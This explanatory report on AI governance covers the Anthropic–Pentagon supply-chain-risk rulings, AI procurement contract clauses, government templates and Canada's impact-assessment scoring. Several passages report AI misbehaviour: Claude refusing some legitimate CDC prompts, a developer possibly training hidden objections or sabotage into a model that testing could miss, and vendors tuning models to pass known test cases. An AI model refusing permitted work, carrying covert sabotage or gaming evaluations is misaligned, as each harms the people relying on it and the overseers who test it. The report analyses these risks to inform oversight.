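The department's other objection concerned training. Michael set it out in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, which was the only risk analysis behind the designation. He first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data. Anthropic answered with evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, and the department did not dispute this. Michael's declaration to the court on 17 March still warned of a shutdown during an operation. His next declaration, a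 week later, discussed only the risk from updates.

The department's later argument was better than its first. It feared that Anthropic could secretly alter the behaviour of a future version of Claude in advance, to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Each new version is a newly trained model that entirely replaces the old one, and its opacity could hide such a change. A developer that trains a model to act on certain values could build its objections to a customer's work into the model without writing them into any contract.

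The majority of the appeal court, the D.C. Circuit, gave this point a great deal of weight. It noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document setting out principles and values, and that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such case from 2025, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and there was no sign that the agency thought the refusals malicious or even negligent.

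### What the judges made of the "black box"

Michael warned in his memorandum that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Lin rejected the claim that Anthropic controlled the model after deployment. She accepted that the model was opaque, but found that competing models were opaque too. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Treating a supplier as a threat only because its model is opaque would therefore rule out every supplier of large language models.

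Lin also thought the department had a reasonable way to protect itself against bad new versions. The department and outside cloud providers test each model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The department decides whether to use a new version, and it offered no evidence that the tests would miss a hidden weakness.

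The department's failure to offer evidence counted heavily in court, but the tests provide less assurance from an engineering standpoint. They can easily miss rare faults, and someone who planted one on purpose would try to make it hard to find. The department could have argued this with expert evidence, but it would then have had to explain why the same tests were good enough for other suppliers.

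The majority on the appeal court drew a different conclusion from the same opacity. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both suggested that unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, might be enough to justify the designation. This argument has some merit, because a buyer that cannot inspect a product has to rely more on its maker, so evidence about the maker's intentions matters more.

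But signing an "any lawful use" clause would not have settled that worry, because a company that signed could still train its objections into the next model, and the department would find this just as hard to detect. Lin noted that the department had described its concern as existing regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the terms. The department could reply that a refusal is some evidence of how a supplier will behave later, but an open refusal is weak evidence of secret sabotage, because a company planning sabotage would have good reason to sign.

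### Two statutes, two rulings

The courts ruled on different designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had acted against it under two laws. Lin considered a defence procurement law that covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The appeal court considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Under the second law, the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary.

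Lin ruled that the statute in her case was aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become a potential enemy by openly insisting on contract terms. Katsas and Rao held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 Act. They relied on the restrictions trained into Claude and on the department's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform when needed.

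The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement, because both courts also had to decide whether the department had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which would violate the First Amendment. Lin found that it had. In his memorandum, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. No one in the department had called the bans a security risk in the two years they had been in force. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

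The majority also looked at the timing but reached the opposite conclusion, that the department acted because Anthropic had refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it the $200 million agreement. Negotiations also continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the term.

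Timing cannot show whether Amodei's refusal of the term or his public criticism of it prompted the government's response, because he did both in the same statement. Officials' words are better evidence, and they support both explanations. Hegseth's post demanded access for every lawful purpose and also mocked the company's ideology. Both the refusal and the publicity probably played a part.

Lin also had much more to review than the appeal court did, including the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The department conceded that no statute authorised that ban. Measures this broad are hard to explain as a way to protect military computers. The appeal court had to consider only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, and that exclusion is easier to defend.

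The courts differed on procedure as well. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard its response before acting, because the matter was not urgent. She also found no sign that the department had seriously considered milder measures, as the statute in her case required. The appeal court held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough. The 2018 Act lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

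Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeal ruling. According to Reason, she concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the department's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary, states that she argued Anthropic did fit the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error, because that argument would have supported the majority.

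On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all the court's active judges instead of a panel of three. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words showed that it had other threats in mind.

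On 20 November, before the full court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a court that agrees to rehear a case may still reach the same result.

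For now both rulings can stand. Lin's order removes the wider bans and the designation under the older law, while the appeal ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A contractor may therefore use Claude to write advertisements but not to write software for the department. Keeping department work separate from other work could be awkward. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely.

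### What other developers agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, that none had ever raised these concerns, and that none would ever have a veto. He had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look isolated. His January instruction applied to every AI contract, so rival developers presumably faced the same clause, but Lin's order does not set out their terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal court.

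According to the order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memorandum that later leaked, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He was writing about a direct competitor on the day his company lost the customer, so his description needs independent support. The order does not explain what the safety layer does or who would check that it works.

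Compliance with any such agreement would be difficult to verify. If the department may do anything lawful, its own lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is lawful, and the supplier may never learn what they decided. A technical filter could enforce a ban without relying on anyone's word, but if it can block a military task, whoever controls it has the kind of veto the department objected to. A filter that only keeps records helps only if someone independent reads them. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so an inspector with security clearance could review a sample of high-scoring prompts and report to Congress without Anthropic seeing any of the prompts.

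### Bargaining power and remedies

Anthropic could not keep two clauses that the department had accepted for two years, even though it was in a stronger position than most suppliers. The government wanted its product enough to consider seizing it by law, and still wanted it after the designation. In April, Anthropic offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy it, according to news reports that Lin cited.

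An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help the department do that. As part of a government, the department also had options that ordinary customers lack. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out that the department invoked a rarely used security law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

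More than a hundred businesses soon contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in total in 2026. These figures come from Anthropic, a party to the litigation, but the department did not rebut them.

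The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A developer that wants a safety restriction in a defence contract now has to weigh the risk of losing the contract and much other business.

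Lin's order gave Anthropic a remedy against punishment, but it does not protect the two bans. She left the department free to stop using Claude and choose a supplier with different terms, and no court has suggested that it must accept either ban. The people the bans were meant to protect could also do little to enforce them. An American whose phone records went into a surveillance system would not be a party to Anthropic's contract, just as the housing benefit claimant was not a party to the council's, and would probably never find out which model had processed the records. The bans also apply only to Claude. If the department replaces it with another company's model, only that company's terms and the law will limit how the department uses the new model.

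## Control clauses in ordinary AI purchases

Few buyers can threaten a supplier the way the Department of War threatened Anthropic. A town council or company that buys an AI tool depends on what the vendor agreed to in the contract. Because the buyer cannot inspect the model, the most useful clauses cover things it can observe from outside, such as error counts, update dates and sums of money.

Suppose the council in the invented example receives 2,000 housing benefit claims a month. Caseworkers check every claim the screening tool flags, and each month about 100 flagged claims, or 5% of all claims, turn out to contain no error. On 1 March the vendor installs a new version of its model, and the number rises to 180, or 9%. Each month, 80 more households now wait for their rent money because the tool wrongly flagged their claims.

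### What each clause would let the council do

A performance threshold can make a decline in the tool's performance a breach of contract. If the council and the vendor agreed that wrongly flagged claims would never exceed 6% of all claims in a month, the new version puts the vendor in breach, whatever the cause. The ceiling allows for chance, because a tool with a true rate of 5% will usually show between 4% and 6% in a month of 2,000 claims. Small groups are harder to protect this way. If only 100 claims a month come from people with several jobs, a true rate of 12% in that group could easily appear as 6% or 18%, so the council would need several months of figures or a larger test on past claims.

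The vendor could also meet the ceiling by flagging fewer claims overall, which would let more real errors through. The contract therefore also needs a threshold for missed errors. To measure these, caseworkers must check a random sample of the claims that the tool did not flag, because nobody would otherwise review them.

Information rights require the vendor to hand over documents such as test results, and audit rights let the buyer or an outside auditor check them. An audit might reveal that the vendor never tested the March version on people with several jobs, but probably not why the model flags them. An audit also takes too long to protect the households waiting in March.

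Advance notice of model changes helps sooner. With 30 days' notice, the council could spend February running the new version in shadow mode. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this as running the AI alongside the existing process without influencing live decisions until the buyer has validated it. The new version would score February's claims while the old one still decided which to check. Caseworkers would have to review the claims that only the new version flagged, ideally after payment so that nobody waited longer. This would take staff time, but the council would discover the 9% rate before it affected anyone and could refuse the update.

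If the council learns of the problem only from its March figures, it needs a right to suspend the tool. Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that a customer can use immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. After suspending the tool, the council would have to check claims by hand or go back to the old version. It can go back only if the vendor has kept the old version running, which may be impossible if the vendor rents the model from a company that has retired it.

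A "retraining window" commits the vendor to update or retrain the model within a set time, say 45 days. The contract should require the vendor to bring the rate below 6% by that deadline, because a vendor can retrain on time and still fail to fix the fault. The council should then repeat all its tests, including the one for missed errors.

The remaining clauses determine who pays. A warranty is a promise that something is true, and the buyer can claim damages if it is not. If the vendor warranted the 6% ceiling, the council can prove a breach from its own records. A warranty that the tool complies with equality law is broader, but a breach is harder to prove. The vendor might argue that the council chose the score above which claims are sent for checking, and Morgan Lewis notes that vendors often prefer to divide responsibility by who controls the relevant process.

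A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay. Suppose the tool is out of use for six weeks and the extra staff cost £45,000. If the council pays the vendor £120,000 a year and the cap is 25% of that, the council can recover at most £30,000 and bears at least £15,000 itself. An indemnity covers claims by outsiders. If a claimant sued the council for discrimination, the vendor would pay the council's costs, provided the indemnity covered that kind of claim and the cap did not apply to it. The 80 households would receive nothing under these clauses unless they sued or the council chose to compensate them.

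Opacity can make vendors wary of accepting such risks. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, law firms might ideally buy a ready-trained model and train it further on their own data, but vendors sometimes refuse to offer this because it could cause liability disputes. If the combined model failed, neither side could easily show whose training was at fault. A vendor that does accept a threshold with an agreed payment will probably charge more or set a generous ceiling.

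### What the official templates contain

Public buyers can take many of these clauses from official documents. The most complete set is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), written for uses that the EU's AI Act treats as a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a lighter version for other systems. The clauses are voluntary and carry a disclaimer that they are not the Commission's official position.

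Most US federal agencies have less choice, because *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for their AI contracts. Vought issued this memorandum, known as M-25-22, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It exempts national security systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, has since drafted a standard clause. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, publishes a toolkit that recommends practices but doesn't provide contract wording to copy.

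The EU clauses give the buyer the strongest audit rights. A public body may audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial modification. The supplier must open its premises and make staff available for interviews. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline to fix them, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions. An audit might be expensive for a small council, because the buyer pays for the auditor and also pays the supplier a fee for the inconvenience, unless the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations.

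Vought relies more on testing. Contracts must let an agency monitor performance regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. The agency must base its independent tests on data it has defined itself, which should resemble the data in actual use and stay hidden from the vendor. A vendor that knew the test cases could tune its model to pass them without improving it elsewhere. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further by letting the government run its own secret benchmarks on the working system at any time.

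GSA's drafts are the most specific about model changes. The first, released in March 2026, asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. The revised version, published in June, requires 30 days' notice of planned material changes and keeps the period of parallel access (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Contractors must also give notice within seven days of identifying a change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, weakens safeguards or degrades performance.

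That seven-day period begins only when the contractor identifies the problem. In the council's case the vendor might never identify it, because only the caseworkers know which flagged claims were correct. A buyer in this position has to collect the figures itself and send them to the vendor.

The EU clauses set no period of advance notice. After a "substantial modification", the supplier must update its documents and repeat its conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. A change is substantial only if it was not planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Whether the March update qualified would depend largely on the accuracy levels the council had written into the contract. M-25-22 merely encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor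 return to the old version if the new one falls short.

None of the templates specifies an acceptable error rate. The European Commission's template has a blank annex for accuracy levels. The ICO's *Contracts and third parties* advises organisations to decide on an acceptable accuracy level before they buy, put targets in the contract, and ask for retraining when needed. It also recommends not buying a system if its bias cannot be mitigated. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the difficult choice of an error rate to a buyer who may never have bought such a system.

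The financial remedies have gaps too. Under the EU clauses, the supplier covers third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". A discrimination claim by a housing benefit claimant might fall outside that wording, so the council would want to add it. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's revised clause makes contractors liable for the cost of removing a system only if the government gives them written notice that they have broken the "unbiased AI principles", which concern truthfulness and political neutrality, and they fail to put this right. The draft also caps this liability at a percentage of the contract's value, and leaves the contracting officer to fill in the percentage.

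GSA narrowed the clause in other ways after industry objected to the March draft. It now covers only large language models, so it would not apply to a conventional statistical screening tool. Contractors do not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Most buyers lose little by not having the weights, but a vendor might also call its test results a trade secret. In March GSA had sought a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", close to the wording at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. The June version limits the licence to the purposes of the contract, but Letson and colleagues note that it still prohibits model refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies.

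GSA also requires the main contractor to pass the relevant duties on to whoever develops, hosts, configures or delivers the model, or to obtain written statements that those companies comply. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the companies using its model and no reason to sign one. Written statements are easier to obtain, but the buyer must then trust a company it has never dealt with.

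GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice of the June draft, presents the draft as a proposal open for comment until 3 August, before any decision on a final rule. The EU clauses have been available since 2023. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls their 2025 update "really minor" and finds that the accompanying commentary gives buyers little help in using the clauses. Publishing a template does not establish even adoption, the lowest of the four levels of evidence, because buyers still have to put the template into their contracts.

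### How seven American cities buy AI

Interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities suggest that most of the AI cities use does not go through the full purchasing process that these templates are meant to improve. In that process, a city publishes its requirements, scores the competing offers and negotiates a contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) conducted the interviews between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*.

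An employee can often buy a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card, because purchases below a certain price don't require competitive bidding. Staff also use free services such as ChatGPT, and companies and universities donate tools. The city generally accepts the vendor's standard terms in all three cases. Some cities instead "piggyback" on a contract another government has negotiated, usually without adding their own terms. A tool's price does not reliably indicate its risk. In one city, for example, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

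AI also reaches cities through contracts they signed for something else. Employees in several cities described vendors adding AI features to software the city depended on, and some could not switch them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but it could hardly have given up software its departments relied on every day.

Even in formal purchases, cities often struggled to get basic information. Vendors declined to fill in standard questionnaires about their systems, citing intellectual property, and some refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups. The council would need those figures to protect people with several jobs. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and once harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One contract allowed a city only five support calls.

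Accuracy figures from vendors did not always help. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy manager in a large city, described asking vendors for a standard statistical measure of accuracy and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Some cities tested systems themselves. Staff in one city devised their own measures to check whether its gunshot detection system still worked, because the vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one.

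Several purchases went better. A drone vendor disclosed the environments where its autonomous system was inaccurate, and the city changed its usage policy to keep the drones out of them. Rebecca, a data chief in another city, asked a vendor for basic performance information, and the vendor said it was proprietary. She refused to buy because her city required every AI purchase to pass a review, and that answer was not acceptable under city policy. Reviewers in other cities could raise the same objection but had no power to stop a purchase, and many systems that fell short of a city's standards were bought anyway.

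These cases show that procurement rules can change decisions, the third level of evidence, but not how often they do. Johnson and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large cities, and they did not interview vendors or residents. Their finding that most AI bypasses formal purchasing comes from employees' accounts, not a count of purchases. They examined cities' contract templates where available, not a sample of signed contracts, so the study does not establish how many vendors accepted an audit right or how many cities used one. They also did not measure whether any clause reduced harm.

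Commentary from the contracts industry is more confident. In a June 2026 column for Above the Law, Olga Mack argued that organisations now govern AI in practice through contracts, whose terms are moving from general promises to logs, audits and rights triggered by how a system behaves. Mack also claimed that more detailed contracts close faster. That would reassure a council worried about scaring off vendors, but Mack gives no figures and heads TermScout, which sells contract analysis.

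### Restrictions that courts may not enforce

AI vendors also use contracts to restrict their users. Their terms of use forbid activities such as spreading disinformation or using a model's outputs to train a competitor. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that American courts may not enforce many of these terms.

They argue that a company can normally license something because it holds a right in it, such as copyright, and can sue people who use it without permission. AI companies generally claim no ownership of what their models write, and probably could not under current law. The model weights can be seen as a purely functional product of training, so they may not qualify for copyright either, and the companies may have nothing to license.

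A company can still argue that the user agreed to the terms and is bound by contract. But federal copyright law sometimes overrides state contract law when a contract restricts material that copyright leaves free for everyone. American courts disagree on how far this goes. Laws against computer hacking and bypassing copy protection offer limited help. Contract terms are also hard to enforce against people who never agreed to them, such as someone who receives a model's output from another user. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on competing with the developer than bans on harmful use.

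As evidence, Henderson and Lemley point out that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce these terms by the time they wrote, although users had broken them many times. The companies had only suspended some accounts. Henderson and Lemley think a likely reason is that the companies doubted they would win. Another possible reason is that many violators are anonymous, abroad or too poor to be worth suing. If so, the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of how a court would rule.

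Henderson and Lemley see some benefit if developers' terms prove unenforceable, because enforceable terms could discourage honest research and let companies restrict competition through rights that copyright law does not give them. They accept that developers would have fewer tools against harmful misuse, but would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban. They also warn governments against relying on private terms that no court has tested. California's AI Transparency Act already requires models to come with certain terms.

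A developer that runs the model on its own servers can argue that it does not need a court to enforce its terms, because it can close a customer's account. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov, and no developer can do it with weights that people have downloaded.

Unenforceable terms may also influence people who do not know that they are unenforceable or cannot afford to find out. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) considers reforms that would void problematic terms and penalise companies for using unenforceable ones. Such penalties would make little sense if customers ignored the terms. This influence may be useful when the term is a safety rule, but it affects cautious users most and those determined to cause harm least.

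The ownership argument matters less for the council's clauses against its vendor than for the vendor's restrictions on what the council does with the scores. If the council withholds payment because 9% of claims were wrongly flagged, it is enforcing a promise about a service, and that promise hardly depends on who owns the outputs or the weights. A negotiated contract is also harder to dismiss than terms that a user clicked through, which is another disadvantage of buying AI on a purchasing card.

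### Whether more governance can mean less control

Adding clauses, reviews and committees also takes time and spreads responsibility. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that regulatory pressure can make an organisation look better governed while weakening its control over AI. The paper is theoretical and does not test the hypothesis on data.

Frimpong describes four ways this might happen. Authority fragments among legal, compliance, ethics and technical departments. Some structures become symbolic, such as an advisory committee that cannot veto anything. The organisation comes to depend on vendors' models and compliance tools, so it loses control but remains responsible for the results. Finally, decisions slow down because nobody is sure who may act.

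The council could run into the last problem if three committees, each meeting once a month, had to approve a suspension in turn. The faulty version might then run for three months and wrongly delay another 240 households. If the contract and the council's own rules let one named official suspend the tool, the official could do so on the day the March figures arrive.

The interviews by Johnson and colleagues support parts of this account. Cities were responsible for systems whose vendors withheld basic facts, and reviewers without a veto saw unsuitable purchases go ahead. But the interviews do not support Frimpong's central claim that adding governance reduces control. The reviewers without a veto may have achieved nothing, yet there is no sign that their cities would have had more control without them. Rebecca's case is evidence against the claim, because a mandatory review gave her the authority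 to refuse. In the city where departments could make small purchases without oversight, an IT director often learned of new tools only after staff had bought them.

The hypothesis is also difficult to test as written. Frimpong expects the effect mainly in organisations that expand formal governance without concentrating the authority to act. Such organisations lack control almost by definition, so finding little control in them would prove nothing about the cause. A better test would compare similar organisations before and after they added a committee or a review, and measure how long each took to stop a faulty system. This comparison could show whether formal governance weakened control or merely failed to improve it.

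Frimpong advises managers to seek stronger audit rights and independent validation from vendors, and to give the people who oversee AI the power to pause it.

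## Impact assessments required by governments: Canada, the EU and the UK

A buyer gets an audit right or a power to suspend only if the vendor agrees to it, but a government can order organisations to assess what an AI system may do to people before the system is used. Canada has required this of federal departments since 2020. The European Union has passed a law with a similar duty that does not apply yet. In Britain, data protection law already requires a narrower kind of assessment, which a regulator can reject.

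### Which Canadian systems need an assessment

Canada's Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees the management of the federal government, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive is a binding internal policy rather than a statute. It makes one senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishing the results before the system goes into use.

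Whether a system needs an assessment depends on the decision it helps to make. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers administrative decisions, which are those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to systems that replace or assist someone's judgement, including simple sets of rules and systems that only give information to the officer who makes the final decision. Tools that estimate the probability of fraud or pick job applicants for interview need an assessment, but a chatbot that directs people to government websites does not.

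A federal department that used the council's benefit screening tool would have to assess it, because the scores determine which claims officers check. The council would not have to, because the directive binds only about 97 federal institutions. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems, although for national security systems the guide encourages departments to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.

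A department must update its assessment when it significantly changes a system, for example by upgrading its analytical capabilities or using it on a different group of people. Retraining a model counts only if it significantly affects what the system can do or how it works. A department may not know whether it does until it tests the new version. The vendor's March update, for instance, nearly doubled the council's wrongly flagged claims without changing the tool's purpose.

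### How the questionnaire produces a score

The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data can add up to 55 points, and questions about the impact on people and the environment up to 52. The rest concern the project (22 points), the system and who is accountable for it (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The raw score is the total as a percentage of 169.

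The questions about the algorithm include whether it can explain how it reaches its outputs and whether it will keep learning in use. Together they are worth 15 points, so a model's opacity can add at most about 9 percentage points to the score through them. A fully explainable system that makes grave decisions can easily score higher than an opaque one that makes minor decisions. This weighting is sensible if harm depends mostly on how people use a system, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether anyone could find out why the system made a mistake.

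Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning the steps the department takes to manage the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 of these points. The other 67 are for data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. The department's raw score is reduced by 15%, but only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

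Suppose the federal department's benefit tool collects 91 of the 169 risk points, or 54%, which puts it in level III (high impact). If the department earns 61 mitigation points, it falls just short of the 80% threshold and the score stays at 54%. One more point would qualify it for the reduction, lowering the score to 54 × 0.85 = 45.9% and moving the tool to level II (moderate impact).

### The duties at each level

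The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which is the Board's staff, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ties each level to a set of duties. The main duties before the June 2025 amendments were as follows.

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Outside review | Human role | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | System may decide alone | None |
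| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing, can be hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

At every level, a federal department must also test its system for bias before launch, monitor the results, consult its lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. If it buys a proprietary system, the government must keep the right to access and test it, and to bring in outside auditors, even if giving up that right would lower the price.

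The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the 2025 amendments, proposed more duties at the lower levels. Departments would have to notify people about automated decisions and train staff even at level I, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at levels I and II.

The draft also proposed that, from level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit should receive a plain description of how the system produced its output, including details of the principal factors, such as their weights. This is easy for a simple scoring formula, but nobody could give a complete description of this kind for a large opaque model. A department could choose a simpler model instead, or use the opaque one only for tasks that never lead to a refusal.

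### What the scoring rewards

In the example, one extra mitigation point could lower the tool from level III to level II and so determine whether it saves the department much work. At level III, an officer would have to make the final decision on all 2,000 claims a month, including those the tool would otherwise send straight to payment. At level II, the tool may approve those claims by itself.

A good argument for this reward is that it gives departments a reason to build audit trails, privacy protections and appeal routes early, when changes are easy to make. In this case, it would also let most claimants receive their money sooner. The reduction cannot move the most dangerous systems out of the top band, because a raw score of 90% still comes to 76.5%, which is level IV.

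The weakness is that a department can earn the points through measures that may have little to do with the safeguard it can then drop. Good privacy protection, for example, does not help a claimant whose claim the tool has wrongly scored. A department that consults nobody would lose all 10 consultation points but could still earn 87% of the mitigation points from the other questions. The single threshold also distorts incentives. A department with 30 points gains nothing by earning 10 more, and one with 62 has no score-related reason to do anything further.

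The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Government of Canada instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets little or no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. It is not cautious for risk questions, where an unknown risk should get the highest score. If the vendor kept details of its data secret, and the department could not answer questions that would have added 10 points, the raw score would fall from 91 points to 81 (48%), and the tool would be placed in level II without any reduction for mitigation.

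A high score also never prohibits a system, though the Treasury Board can refuse to approve one at level IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses to address this. Its examples included using AI to judge people's skills by inferring their emotions, and taking police action based only on a predicted probability of crime.

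### Who checks the answers

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. At levels II and III they also need a peer review by a qualified outside expert, and at level IV by at least two. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to first check the answers against the department's documents and confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has dealt with the problem.

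A careful reviewer could therefore notice that a department had scored well only because it knew little about its vendor's system. But level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scored its system at level I would avoid the review that might have revealed the error.

The department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the review and must manage any conflict of interest. The guide recommends experts from outside the department. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. They should have access to the model where possible, but they do not have to reproduce its results, so a peer review can be much less demanding than a bias audit. The department may publish a summary instead of the full report. It must write a response explaining which recommendations it has rejected and why,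 but it only has to consider publishing that response.

### Published assessments and the federal AI register

Compliance seems to have started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems. The register covers systems reported by 42 institutions, at every stage from early research to full deployment (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries.

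Many registered systems need no assessment, so comparing the number of published assessments with the number of registered systems would not give a compliance rate. Of the 409 systems, 39%, or about 160, were in production and 44% were in development. Das and colleagues also found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, and many of these search documents, draft text or summarise meetings.

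Even a tool that only officials use can still affect the public. The register includes SSAName3, a name-matching tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. Such matching falls under the directive if officers use the result to make an administrative decision, unless the agency acquired the tool before April 2020 and has not significantly changed it since.

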